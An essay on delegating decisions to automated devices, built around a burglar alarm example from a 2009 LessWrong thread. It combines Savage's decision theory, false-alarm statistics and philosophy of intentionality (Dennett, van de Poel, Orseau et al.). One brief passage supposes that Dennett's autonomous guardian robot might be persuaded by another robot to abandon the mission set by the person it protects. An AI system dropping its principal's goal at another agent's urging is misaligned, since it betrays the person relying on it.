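# Delegating decisions to automated devices, and whether the device's decision reflects its owner's values

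## The alarm that calls the police: the example and the question

Delegation means letting another person or a device choose an action on one's behalf. For example, a thermostat turns on the boiler while the household sleeps, a spam filter discards a message that its recipient never sees, and an AI agent may answer a shopkeeper's customer. A device here is any artefact that takes in signals and selects an action without consulting its owner. The owner is the person who acquires the device, chooses its settings and lets it decide for her. The maker is whoever designed or trained it, usually a company with no direct knowledge of her home.

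A burglar alarm is a simple case. A woman installs a camera in her hall and a unit that telephones the police. Months later, while she is away, someone comes through the back door and the unit makes the call. She has never seen the intruder and never thought about that particular night, but there would have been no call if she had not installed the alarm. In what sense was the decision to call the police hers? The answer affects who should apologise if the intruder turns out to be a plumber, and what she should change to prevent the same thing from happening again.

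The example comes from a 2009 comment thread on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. The commenters were arguing about human preferences, and the alarm came up late in the discussion, almost by accident.

### Map and territory

The argument uses two terms common on LessWrong, map and territory. A map is an internal model of the world, such as a woman's beliefs about her street, her locks and where her family is. The territory is the world itself. The two can differ, as when a burglar is standing in the hall but the woman's map still shows an empty house. A device can also have a map, in a limited sense. If the alarm's software has recorded a person in the hall, that record is a model of the hall, and it may be wrong.

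On 4 June 2009 a user named taw started a thread called *Post Your Utility Function*. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Decision theorists use it to represent her values, meaning what she cares about. Taw had listed some wants and tried to give each one points, but failed. Taw would imagine swapping X for Y and often refuse, then also refuse to swap Y for X. Two months later the numbers looked plainly wrong. *How to determine your utility function* (2011) expresses some shock that hardly anybody in the thread had any idea what their function was. Doubt about whether such functions suit human beings has lasted, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues at length against treating preferences as the foundation of AI alignment.

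An alarm needs much less than a complete utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, asked in the thread how anyone could help a person who did not have one. Another commenter replied that a helper may need only the person's preferences to be complete and transitive, meaning that she can compare any two of the options in front of her, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. An alarm's owner has only a few outcomes to compare, such as a burglary that the police interrupt, a burglary that nobody notices, and a police visit for no reason. She also needs some idea of how much worse one is than another.

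The argument over map and territory began when one commenter asked what a utility function should assign numbers to. The commenter suggested whole histories of the world, since a parent may value raising a child and not just the child's existence. Someone answered that any such set of histories must come from the person's map. A user called conchis objected that he wanted his friends to actually like and respect him, not just to feel that they did. P.J. Eby, who argued the opposite side at length, replied that whatever a person labels "reality" is also part of her map, so her preferences are never about anything outside it.

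Another user, Cyan, raised a harder case. He would prefer a faithful spouse, but if his spouse cheated, he would rather find out than go on believing that she hadn't. Eby thought the distinction moot, since a deceived husband behaves exactly as a husband with a faithful wife does. Cyan replied that the preference does affect behaviour, but earlier, because a man who has it and thinks the chance of infidelity is one half will look for more information. That seems right, and it applies to alarms too, since an owner who cared only about believing that her house was safe would do best with an alarm that never rang.

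Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), a follow-up to the thread, identifies the mistake more precisely. A person weighing a plan imagines several futures, scores each one, and averages the scores according to how probable each future is. All of this happens in her head, but the scores need not measure her own later experiences. She can score an imagined future on anything in it, including how many people are alive or whether her friend has recovered. De Blanc thinks his opponents confuse the mind that does the calculating with the future mind that appears inside the calculation. One reader objected that an agent has access only to its sense data, and must reconstruct the world from them before it can score anything. This limits how well an owner can tell whether things are going as she wants, but she may well still want nobody to rob her house, whether or not she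 ever hears of the attempt.

### Three comments about an alarm

A user called orthonormal tried to reconcile the two sides. He agreed with Eby that a person evaluates everything using her current map, and with Eby's opponents that she is evaluating the future territory. He added that any workable way of calculating her utility will depend on her map. For example, if all pigs acquired human thoughts and emotions overnight, his own view of pig farming would change only when he learned of it.

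The alarm example was a reply to this, apparently from Vladimir Nesov. Suppose someone installs an alarm that uses a video camera to recognise movement and, if armed, calls the police. She has delegated part of her map-making and part of her decision-making to it. She does not know what kind of intruder may come, and she does not decide beforehand whether to call the police. The alarm makes that decision by itself, according to whichever part of her values it implements. Nesov concluded that her map is not involved in the decision.

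The answer, which Orthonormal seems to have written, is that the owner based her decisions to install and arm the alarm on her map of the world. She would not have bought it if she had thought a burglary next to impossible, or if she had expected passing trains to set it off every five minutes. People often bring things about by causing other people or machines to act, and they evaluate such choices as they do any others.

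Eby then asked whether the alarm had preferences about the world at all or merely produced outputs from inputs, and argued that any preferences in the system belonged to its maker. Nesov and orthonormal had left the maker out, writing as if the alarm involved only the owner and the burglar. Most owners, though, buy an alarm that other people designed for customers in general.

### One break-in, step by step

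Nesov's alarm reacts to movement. A newer design makes it easier to see where each piece of information comes from. *A security system based on face identification*, a tutorial by the software company Viam, explains how to build an alarm that recognises faces. The builder first collects photographs of everybody the system should know. The software then uses one model to detect people in the camera's pictures and another to identify their faces from the photographs. When a person appears, the software starts a countdown, then triggers the alarm unless it has recognised the face. Suppose an owner buys a system like this ready-made, and the alarm is a call to the police.

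She buys the alarm in March, relying on her own map, which consists of her beliefs about burglaries in her street, how the police treat such calls, and the product. If she wrongly thinks the camera works in the dark, she has bought a different device from the one she has in mind. The alarm already contains its maker's map. Engineers who have never seen her hall chose a model that tells people from dogs and coats on hooks, and assumed that a visitor's face would be visible.

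To set up the alarm, the owner loads photographs of herself, her husband and their two children, and picks a sensitivity from a menu according to how she weighs a missed burglary against a false call. The photographs give the device a copy of her knowledge of who belongs in the house, but the copy doesn't update when her knowledge changes. The sensitivity setting reduces some of her values to a single menu choice. The maker's program and the owner's settings together form a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible signal, including signals that neither the maker nor the owner has imagined.

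In August the family goes on holiday, and she arms the alarm on the way out. She is again relying on her own map, which is five months newer than the copy in the device. She believes that nobody has any reason to enter the house before Sunday. If she has forgotten that her brother has a key and promised to water the plants, the mistake is in her map, and neither the camera nor the maker's models can correct it. Once the alarm is armed, her map is not used again until somebody telephones her.

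At ten past three on Wednesday morning a man forces the back door, and the camera picks up movement in the hall. Only the device's map is in use now, and it shows a person in the hall. The owner is asleep in a cottage two hundred miles away, and her map still shows an empty house. She bought the device because its map would be more accurate than hers on this one point.

The software compares the man's face with the photographs and finds no match. The map in use is still the device's, but it combines a picture from the hall, models from the maker and photographs from the owner. Nesov's statement that her map is not involved therefore goes too far for an alarm of this type. The comparison uses part of her map from March, though not her map as it stands in August. Orthonormal's reply also needs a limit, because the map that led her to install the alarm contained no belief, true or false, about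 this man.

The software has established only that the face is unfamiliar. The maker assumed, when writing the program, that an unfamiliar face probably belongs to a burglar, and the owner accepted that assumption, perhaps without noticing, when she bought the product. Nobody makes that judgment on the night. A locksmith sent by the landlord would also be unfamiliar to the software, but it would recognize a dishonest cousin whose photograph the owner had loaded.

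When the countdown ends, the unit calls the police. It does not reassess the situation in the hall, because its policy allows only one action once the software has failed to recognise the face. The call sends a police car to the house, though the officer who answers has her own understanding of the situation and decides what to do with the report. The owner learns what has happened when the officer rings the cottage.

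### Who judged, whose values, whose act

The exchange on LessWrong ran together three questions that the break-in keeps apart.

One question is who judged this event. The device did that night, if judging means sorting what was in front of the camera into a category that an act depended on. This is the part of Nesov's comment that holds up best. Orthonormal's reply does not contradict it, because deciding to own an alarm is different from classifying a man in a hall.

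Whose values a call serves depends on its results. It serves the owner if the police catch a thief, but it serves nobody if they arrest her brother, who came to water the plants. A maker who fears complaints about missed burglaries more than complaints about false calls might make every alarm very sensitive by default, and some of the resulting calls would protect the maker's reputation while harming the owner's standing with the police. Nesov took it for granted that the alarm implements some part of the owner's values, and Eby assigned any values in it to the maker. One can find out whom a particular call benefited without deciding whether the alarm has values of its own.

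A further question is whose act the call was and who must answer for it. Orthonormal's reply suggests it was the owner's, since she set up the alarm knowing roughly what it would do. But setting it up cannot be enough to make the call hers. If she had hired a house-sitter who heard the back door open and called the police, she would have set that up too, yet most people would still say the house-sitter made the call.

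Whether the call serves the owner and whether she is responsible for it can vary independently. If a neighbour saw the man at the back door and rang the police unasked, the call would serve the owner as well as the alarm's would, but it would be the neighbour's act alone. The alarm's call about the brother with the watering can was a mistake and did the owner no good, yet she is probably the one who owes him an apology, and if the town charges for false alarms, she will get the bill.

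Orthonormal gave up the argument with Nesov because he could think of no situation in which the two of them would predict or decide anything differently. He was probably right about the alarm's behaviour. They might still have disagreed about the apology, where much depends on what the owner decided when she armed the alarm. She chose a policy under which that night's signal, like a great many other possible signals, would lead to a call, rather than deciding to call the police at ten past three on Wednesday.

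## Choosing a rule in advance instead of an act

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, an owner who arms an alarm makes one decision, choosing a whole policy from those available to her.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage set out the vocabulary for this. A state is one way the world might be, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten.

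Savage considered the objection that a ruined omelette leads to another decision, about what to have for breakfast instead. He replied that "break into bowl" should be divided into several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, having toast or taking the family to a restaurant. The apparent chain of decisions then becomes a single choice of a plan. Installing an alarm is also a choice of a plan. Having the unit call the police whenever it detects movement is one act in Savage's sense, and having it only sound a siren is another.

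### The value of a policy

Write s for a state, x for a signal and d for a policy, so that d(x) is the act the device takes when it receives signal x. P(s) is the probability the owner gives to a state before any signal arrives, and P(x|s) is the probability of the signal if that state holds. U(a, s) is the utility to her of act a in state s. The expected utility of the policy is then

EU(d) = Σₛ Σₓ P(s) P(x|s) U(d(x), s)

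She multiplies the probability of each combination of state and signal by the utility of what the device would do in that case, then adds up the results.

Comparing all the policies in this way would soon become unmanageable, but there is a shortcut. P(s)P(x|s) is the probability that the state and the signal occur together. It also equals P(x)P(s|x), where P(s|x) is the probability of the state once the signal has arrived. The sum can therefore be regrouped by signal:

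EU(d) = Σₓ P(x) [ Σₛ P(s|x) U(d(x), s) ]

Each signal now has its own bracket, and the act chosen for that signal appears in no other bracket. The owner can therefore maximize the total by maximizing each bracket separately. The bracket for a signal is the expected utility of an act to someone who has seen that signal. The best policy therefore prescribes, for each signal, the act that the owner would choose after seeing it.

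Savage worked through an example about a shopper who may buy up to three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality. If he judges by appearance alone, he does best to buy one pound, which is worth 1 unit of utility to him. If the grocer lets him taste a few first, the tasting can have five outcomes. A rule sets one of four amounts for each outcome, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible rules. The shopper can find the best one without comparing them all, by working out the best amount for each outcome separately. That rule is to buy nothing after the worst outcome, one pound after either of the next two, two pounds after the fourth, and three pounds after the best. It is worth about 1.26 units, so the tasting is worth about 0.26 units to him. A free tasting can't leave him worse off in expectation, because he can ignore it.

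Choosing in advance is guaranteed to match choosing later only if the owner's values stay the same, her probabilities change only through what she learns from the signal, and nobody reacts to the policy itself. P(s) in the formula doesn't vary with d, so the formula doesn't account for a burglar who sees the alarm company's sticker and goes to another house.

The later choice is also based only on the device's signal. If the owner were standing in the hall, she would see her brother's face as well as the movement, and might rightly act differently.

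If the alarm receives a signal that its owner considers impossible, it will still do something, but the calculation doesn't help choose what. Savage noted that when an observation has probability zero, it makes no difference to the person which act the rule attaches to it.

### The threshold for calling the police

The alarm in its simplest form has two states, burglary and no burglary, and two signals, since the sensor either triggers during the night or stays quiet. It can call or not call. Suppose that a call during a burglary is worth G more to the owner than no call, and that a needless call costs her C. If p is the probability of a burglary given the signal, calling is worth pG − (1 − p)C more than not calling. She should want a call when this is above zero, which means when

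p > C / (C + G)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It depends only on her values, and the sensor's accuracy has no effect on it.

Suppose the alarm's owner expects a burglary on 1 night in 1,000. The sensor triggers on 95% of nights with a burglary and on 2% of nights without one. She values a justified call at 2,000 and a needless one at −50. The chance of a burglary and a trigger on the same night is 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, and the chance of a trigger without a burglary is 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.01998. When the sensor triggers, the probability of a burglary is therefore 0.00095 / 0.02093, or about 0.045. This is above the threshold for calling, which is 50 / 2,050, or about 0.024, so the alarm should call.

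If a needless call costs her 150, perhaps because the police in her town charge for it, the threshold rises to 150 / 2,150, or about 0.070, and the alarm should not call. The sensor and the probability of a burglary are the same as before, and only her values have changed. With two signals and two acts there are four policies, and the formula gives each a value per night, compared with never calling:

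| Policy | Needless call costs 50 | Needless call costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 0 |
| Call if the sensor triggers | +0.90 | −1.10 |
| Call every night | −47.95 | −147.85 |
| Call only if the sensor stays quiet | −48.85 | −146.75 |

Even if an alarm should call once it is installed, it may not be worth buying. If the units are dollars, the 0.90 comes to about $27 a month. Monitoring fees average about $35 a month, according to *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, an American guide for police departments from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The owner would need another benefit to justify the fee. Deterrence may well provide it, as the guide cites American and British studies that found alarms to be among the most effective deterrents to burglary.

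In the 2009 exchange, orthonormal gave two reasons why someone would not install an alarm, and the formula can be used to check both. One was that she thought there was virtually no chance of a burglary. If a needless call has a cost of 50, calling whenever the alarm triggers is not worthwhile if she expects burglaries less often than about one night in 1,900. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a rate of 41.9 burglaries per 1,000 urban American households in 2004, or about one night in 8,700 for an average household. At that rate, the probability that a trigger meant a burglary would be only about 0.005, well below the threshold. For calling to be worthwhile, an average household would need a sensor that triggered falsely on fewer than about one quiet night in 230.

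Orthonormal's other case was an alarm that passing trains set off every five minutes. The risk of burglary may be as high as before, but the sensor is useless because it is certain to trigger at some point in the night whether or not there is a burglar. A trigger therefore leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.001. If every train led to a separate call, there would be 96 needless calls in eight hours, at a cost of 4,800.

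Orthonormal was right that the owner's map settles both cases. She can estimate the risk of burglary and notice the railway line before she buys anything, and the values G and C are her own. The two sensor rates come partly from the maker, who may have measured how often the camera detects a person, but the rate of false triggers also depends on her household. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists wrong keypad codes, open windows, roaming pets and helium balloons among the causes of false alarms, so an owner with a cat and forgetful teenagers has information about the 2% false-trigger rate that the maker lacks.

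She cannot know in advance x, the fact that the sensor has triggered tonight. Only the device registers it at the time, and the formula supports this part of Nesov's claim. The device need not contain any of the other quantities, because a wire from the sensor to the telephone is enough to carry out the policy. Two owners could have identical units whose wiring is right for the one who loses 50 by a needless call but wrong for the one who loses 150.

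### Looking before leaping

All of this assumes that the owner can list the states and signals that matter. Savage connected this assumption with the proverb "Look before you leap", which recommends planning for everything in advance, and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which recommends waiting. He built his theory on the first proverb, but he thought it "utterly ridiculous" to take it to its logical extreme, where a person would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in every detail, and choose one now. He thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

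His solution was to consider only what he called a small world, a problem simplified enough that one can plan before acting. He could not give rules for choosing a small world, and believed the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. The alarm with two states and two signals is a very small world.

In Savage's account, each state of a small world groups many states of the full world, which he called the grand world. "No burglary" includes an empty house, the brother with the watering can and the landlord's locksmith. The consequences are simplified too. Savage described a man who seems to be choosing between two certain things, a sedan and a convertible, although the convertible will be worth its relative fragility only if he takes the long holiday he hopes to have somewhere warm. The owner's figure of 2,000 for a justified call is uncertain in the same way, since it averages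 over cases where the police arrive in five minutes and cases where they arrive after an hour.

The owner could make the small world larger. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage would add that question to the description of the states, giving four states instead of two. The owner could likewise add questions such as whether the police will come promptly or whether anybody with a key is visiting, though she can add only the questions she thinks of. Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, so ten questions give 1,024 states and twenty give over a million. Each state needs a probability, and a utility for every act. The number of possible signals grows even faster, since a picture made of only a hundred black or white dots has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

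A small world can also mislead someone who reasons consistently within it. Suppose a friend tries to find out how likely the owner thinks a burglary is by offering her bets that pay £1,000 if one happens. If the money would be worth twice as much to her after a burglary, because she would have a door and a laptop to replace, she will bet as if a burglary were about twice as likely as she believes. Savage called a small world that is consistent but has the wrong probabilities a pseudo-microcosm. A small world has the right probabilities if the difference in value between the prizes doesn't depend on the event in question, as with numbered tickets drawn from a drum. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he had no practical test for one and considered that a reason for caution.

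The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes Savage's restriction very seriously. On his reading, Savage expected a person to start with gut feelings, imagine the information she might later receive, check whether her answers were consistent, and revise them until they were. Someone who has done this has no reason to change her mind when one of the imagined events occurs. But she can't have done it in a large world, and Binmore argues that she would be foolish not to think again if something happens whose implications she never worked out. An owner who has left the decision to a device can't think again if she is asleep two hundred miles away at the time.

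Small models are still useful. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, Leonard Savage's son, Sam Savage (2020), compares them to paper aeroplanes, which teach something true about flight although nobody would travel in one. He also combines his father's two proverbs and suggests that the more options people have in place for crossing bridges, the less they need to look before they leap. Alarm companies already offer one such option. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the monitoring company telephones the owner when an alarm goes off, and calls the police only if nobody answers or whoever answers gives the wrong code. An owner who answers can explain that her brother is watering the plants, even if she forgot about him when she armed the alarm.

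### False alarms and who pays for them

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing estimates that American police responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, most of them from burglar alarms, at a cost of $1.8 billion. Between 94 and 98 per cent of alarm calls were false.

This doesn't prove that the alarms were badly set. In the example, the alarm that ought to call is wrong about 95% of the time. An owner who gains 2,000 from a justified call and loses 50 from a needless one should accept up to forty needless calls for each justified one, which is a false alarm rate of nearly 98%. If a needless call costs her 150, she should accept only about thirteen.

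Some recent figures for real alarms are too low even for the more tolerant owner. KERA News' *False alarms on Fort Worth security systems stretch police resources* (2024) reports that police in Fort Worth, Texas, responded to more than 10,600 alarm calls in the first half of 2024, and fewer than 2% led to a police report. In Pittsburgh, according to CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false*, nearly 9,100 burglar alarm calls in 2023 led to 39 reports. Only six of those incidents involved a real alarm, a break-in in progress or a suspect nearby.

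Whether a device should call the police depends on what its owner counts as a justified call. The Associated Press (2014) reported that 28,500 of the 31,760 burglary alarm calls in Austin, Texas, in the previous year were false. The police chief said the other 3,000 or so involved some evidence of a break-in. A rate of about one in ten is enough to justify calling even if a needless call costs 150. But when the city last counted arrests, for 2006, it found eleven from commercial alarms and none from residential ones. An owner who wants an arrest should therefore value a call very differently from one who wants the police to find a broken door before it rains.

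The owner's C also leaves out costs to other people, so a policy that is best for her can be a bad one once those costs are included. Dividing the $1.8 billion by the 36 million activations gives $50 each. Suppose the 50 in the example is also in dollars and covers only her own trouble and embarrassment. Adding the police's $50 doubles the cost of a needless call to 100 and raises the threshold to about 0.048. The probability of a burglary after a trigger is about 0.045, so the alarm should no longer call.

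The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes how false alarms affect people other than the owner. Each one takes about 20 minutes of police time, usually for two officers, and other callers wait longer. Neighbours put up with the noise. In Dallas in 2004, the 86% of households and businesses without alarms subsidised the police response for the 14% that had them. Burglary is concentrated in and around low-income areas, while alarms are more common in affluent ones, so a department that assigns officers by number of calls may send too few of them to the areas with the most burglary. Many departments allow several false alarms before they fine anyone, so an owner has little reason to consider these effects when she chooses a setting.

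Fines can make her include some of them. Claims Journal (2013) reported that Des Moines, Iowa, had collected $138,000 for nearly 2,397 billable false alarms in the previous year, or about $58 each. In the example, a charge of that size would turn the decision against calling. Yet the number of alarms in Des Moines had stayed relatively flat since the city began charging in 2008. The fines may have prevented an increase, or owners may have paid them without changing anything. Some owners probably couldn't have changed much, if the maker had set the policy and they could only choose whether to arm the alarm.

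Police departments have also adopted their own policies for responding to alarms. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* states that officers do not respond to sensor or motion activations alone, and asks for further evidence such as audio, video or an eyewitness. The trade publication SecurityInfoWatch's *The Smart Money* reports that Las Vegas police broadcast the alarm but by default send nobody, and that Milwaukee requires a private guard to check first. For the owner of a simple motion alarm in Seattle, a justified call brings no officer, so she loses most of the 2,000 she expected from it. The policy that was right for her in a city that answered every alarm would therefore be wrong in Seattle, even if her house, sensor and risk of burglary were the same.

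## Whether a device has values or only carries someone else's

An owner who minds needless calls more than her neighbour does can set her alarm's threshold higher so that it calls less often. The alarm will then behave as if needless calls mattered to it. In the 2009 thread, P.J. Eby denied that anything matters to an alarm, and he thought the same was true of people.

### Eby's argument

Put together, Eby's comments make the following argument:

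- An alarm produces outputs from inputs. Its controller contains variables, such as a sensitivity setting, and nothing else that could count as a preference.
- If the system contains any preference about the world, that preference belongs to the maker, because the alarm only implements the maker's values.
- People stand to natural selection as the alarm stands to its maker. What a woman calls her preferences are variables in a controller that evolution built.
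- Natural selection has no preferences.
- Nobody, therefore, has preferences about the world. There are only control systems whose internal states correspond to their surroundings.

Eby supported this with a view of what it means for one thing to be about another. He wrote that a rock that happens to look like the moon is not about the moon, and that any link between them exists only in the mind of someone who notices the likeness. He thought the same was true of a thermostat's reading and the room's temperature.

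An alarm turns inputs into outputs, but Eby thought brains do too, so this can't show that alarms lack preferences unless it also shows that no physical system could have them. Vladimir Nesov defined a preference as an ordering of possible worlds, or of gambles over them. An agent uses its model of the world to find the act that leads to the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. A simple motion alarm has no preferences in this sense, because a wire from a sensor to a telephone doesn't compare anything. Its owner has them when she weighs one threshold against another. Eby accepted the definition as useful, though he thought it had little to do with what people ordinarily feel and mean by the word. He also doubted that an agent could act on the world and not merely on its model of the world. But an alarm can bring the police to the actual house even though its record of a man in the hall is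 only a model.

Eby's comparison between people and thermostats is weaker. He wrote that a thermostat prefers only that its sensor match its setting. If someone holds a lit match under the sensor, the heating stops even though the room is cold, because the thermostat cannot distinguish a warm room from a warm sensor. People can make that kind of distinction, as in a choice Orthonormal imagined between two futures for his sister. In one, she lives happily on Mars and he never hears from her again. In the other, she dies and a chatbot with no feelings impersonates her in cheerful weekly conversations. He will forget having chosen either way. He would pick Mars without hesitation, although the chatbot would make his weeks more pleasant.

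Eby replied that orthonormal was only avoiding the pain he would feel at the moment he chose his sister's death. Orthonormal answered that his reaction was how he evaluated an imagined future. Orthonormal's answer is better, since the thought hurts only because his sister is dead in it, and an explanation that begins with his feelings still has to include her.

Eby's remaining claims are that an alarm's preferences belong to its maker and that people are artefacts of natural selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had discussed both more than twenty years earlier.

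### The coin machine in Panama

In an essay he first circulated in 1986, Dennett used a drinks machine to examine intentionality, the property of being about something. The machine was built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a certain physical state and releases a drink. A good enough slug puts it into the same state. The machine counts as a quarter detector that slugs sometimes fool, rather than a detector of both quarters and slugs, only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters, and not because of anything inside it.

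Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 had the same weight, size and metal as American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine accepts them just as it accepted quarters at home, but there an American quarter is the slug. Dennett thought that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a correct detection. If the machine reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although the machine could acquire a purpose as soon as someone noticed it was useful.

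This example refutes Eby's claim about the maker. The American factory built a quarter detector, but in Panama the machine serves the franchise holder's purpose. An alarm's purpose can change in the same way. Suppose a woman's father has dementia and wanders at night. She points the alarm's camera at his bedroom door and replaces the police number with her own. When he gets up at two in the morning and her telephone rings, the device has worked, though by the maker's standards it has given a false alarm. It serves her preference, which the maker may never have considered.

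Eby also asked whether an alarm that nobody made, one that "just happened to be formed by a spontaneous jumbling of parts", would still have preferences, and whether they would be about the world. Dennett's treatment of the misdirected coin machine suggests that the alarm's first call might save a house but would serve nobody's purpose. If the householder then kept the alarm because it called the police about burglars, later calls would serve her purpose. The example is a good argument against the view that an alarm's preferences lie in its wiring, but it doesn't help show that the householder has no preferences.

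### The robot and the sleeper

In Dennett's other case, a person wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She can have herself put to sleep in a capsule until 2401, but something must protect the capsule and supply it with energy for more than four hundred years. A fixed installation can't move if somebody decides to build a motorway through it, so she builds a giant robot and goes to sleep inside.

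She cannot supervise the robot, and it will meet conditions she never considered, including other robots competing for the same fuel. It must therefore make its own plans and work out lesser goals from its task of keeping her alive. Some of these may be bad. The robot could spend a century on a mistaken project, or another robot could persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

Some philosophers, among them Jerry Fodor and John Searle, hold that minds have original intentionality and that artefacts have only intentionality derived from people. They would have to say that a robot built to preserve a sleeping person doesn't really plan anything. Dennett replied with Richard Dawkins's picture of living things as survival machines, which natural selection built and which ultimately benefit their genes. If the robot can have only borrowed purposes, then people, as survival machines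 for their genes, have only borrowed purposes too. Dennett accepted this conclusion, because he thought that all purposes are derived and that this doesn't make human purposes any worse.

Eby compared people to artefacts in the same way and concluded that nobody has preferences about anything. His conclusion requires a further assumption, that a purpose can come only from something that already has one. Natural selection produced lungs without having lungs, so it is hard to see why it couldn't produce preferences without having preferences. People's preferences also don't always match those one might ascribe to their genes. A couple who decide not to have children are acting on a preference that it would be very odd to ascribe to natural selection.

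Fodor's side can answer that Dennett has given up something obvious. Suppose Jones sees what he thinks is a horse. He then travels to a planet where the animals that look like horses are another species, which Dennett called schmorses, and sees one. Believers in original intentionality say there is a fact about whether Jones now believes he sees a horse, a schmorse, or perhaps neither, even if no one could find out which. Dennett denied that there is any fact here beyond the best interpretation of Jones's behaviour and history, just as with the coin machine.

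Fred Dretske, who also held that current computers lack something essential to minds, thought a machine might gain original intentionality by learning. The functions that engineers give it are only assigned, but its internal states could acquire functions of their own as it responded to its surroundings. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and use, and that nothing marks where one ends and the other begins. If a device's maker retrained it every few months, the line would be even harder to draw.

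None of these philosophers thought that a simple artefact such as the coin machine had purposes of its own, and a motion alarm is no more complicated. They disagreed about whether the robot had its own purposes, and about whether people do.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

An artefact might still embody a value without having a mind. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes have defended this view. A value, for van de Poel, is something that people have good reason to favour, so safety can be a value even where a particular owner doesn't care about it. He distinguishes three ways in which an artefact and a value can be connected:

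- Its intended values are those that its designers want it to serve.
- Its embodied values are those that its designers made it to serve and that it does serve, because of that design, when people use it properly.
- Its realised values are those that it serves in actual use.

A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build dikes to keep out floods, and dikes do keep them out. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because its designer made it to cut bread.

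If an alarm's maker wants to protect households but the camera doesn't work in the dark, safety is an intended value that the alarm does not embody. If the camera works but the owner has forgotten that her brother is coming to water the plants, the alarm embodies safety but does not realise it that night, when it only frightens her brother. Van de Poel similarly argues that a single fatal accident would not prove that a self-driving car was unsafe, since exceptional circumstances or irregular use might explain it.

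The distinction helps in deciding what to change. The owner with the forgotten brother should use the alarm differently, while the camera needs a new design. Sometimes designers must also add to the values they intend. If the face-recognition software failed much more often for people with dark skin, its maker would have reason to design for equal treatment as well as safety, even if nobody meant it to discriminate. Van de Poel thinks AI systems need particular attention because they may lose the values built into them as they adapt.

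Joseph Pitt denies that artefacts embody values at all, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014) whose title begins "Guns don't kill, people kill". On this view, safety is what the maker aims for and the owner hopes for, and the alarm itself contains only a camera, a program and a telephone line. But if two alarms differ only in the threshold that the maker has fixed, the same woman, using them in the same way, would get more visits from the police with one than with the other. Someone who agrees with Pitt can fairly say that the difference between the alarms is physical and that the judgment behind it was the maker's. This still concedes that the maker's judgment goes on having effects in her hall long after the maker has finished with the product, which is most of what van de Poel and Kroes need for their argument.

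Another objection is that artefacts do carry values, but their designers' intentions don't determine which ones. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, argues that appealing to intentions makes the values hard to discover and leaves no room for them to change. He would look instead at an artefact's affordances, the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances. This approach suits the case of the woman who watches over her father, since anyone can see what the alarm leads her to do without consulting its designers. The approach is also broad. An alarm makes the neighbours more likely to lose sleep, for example, and someone has to decide whether that is one of its values or merely one of its effects.

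### Two tests for an agent

A device might have goals of its own, in addition to any values its designers build into it. Two groups of researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, have proposed formal tests of whether a device does. Both groups start from Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

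Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One gives a rule that connects inputs to outputs. The other gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does what would best achieve it. (They call a system of the first kind a "device", a narrower use of the word than usual, so "mechanism" is clearer.) If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

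P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over the possible goals. M_d is the same probability averaged over the possible rules.

We can try their method on the motion alarm. Suppose the sensor triggers on two of 100 nights, and the alarm calls only on those two. Treated as a mechanism, the alarm has one tendency to call when the sensor triggers and another when it doesn't. If every tendency from never to always is equally likely beforehand, the probability of n calls in a row, or of n nights without one, is 1/(n + 1). M_d is therefore 1/3 × 1/99, or 1/297.

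If the alarm is an agent, its goal might be to bring the police to burglaries at the costs given earlier, with a needless call costing 50. It would best serve that goal by calling after a trigger and otherwise staying silent. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of 100 nights without a mistake is 1/101. If this is the only possible goal, M_g is 1/101 and the probability that the alarm is an agent is about 0.75. If there are ten equally likely goals and the other nine fit the behaviour badly, M_g falls to about 1/1,010 and the probability to about 0.23.

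Nothing about the alarm differs between the two calculations. Orseau and colleagues would accept this, because they think that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge. They use Dennett's example of a thermostat, which sits on a "knife edge" because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is easier to explain with Newton's laws than with a wish to reach the ground. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is easier to explain by saying that it is trying to win. Although it only reacts to positions, describing it as a mechanism means listing a great many apparently arbitrary numbers. An alarm that recognises faces with a large trained model is closer to AlphaGo in this respect than a motion sensor is.

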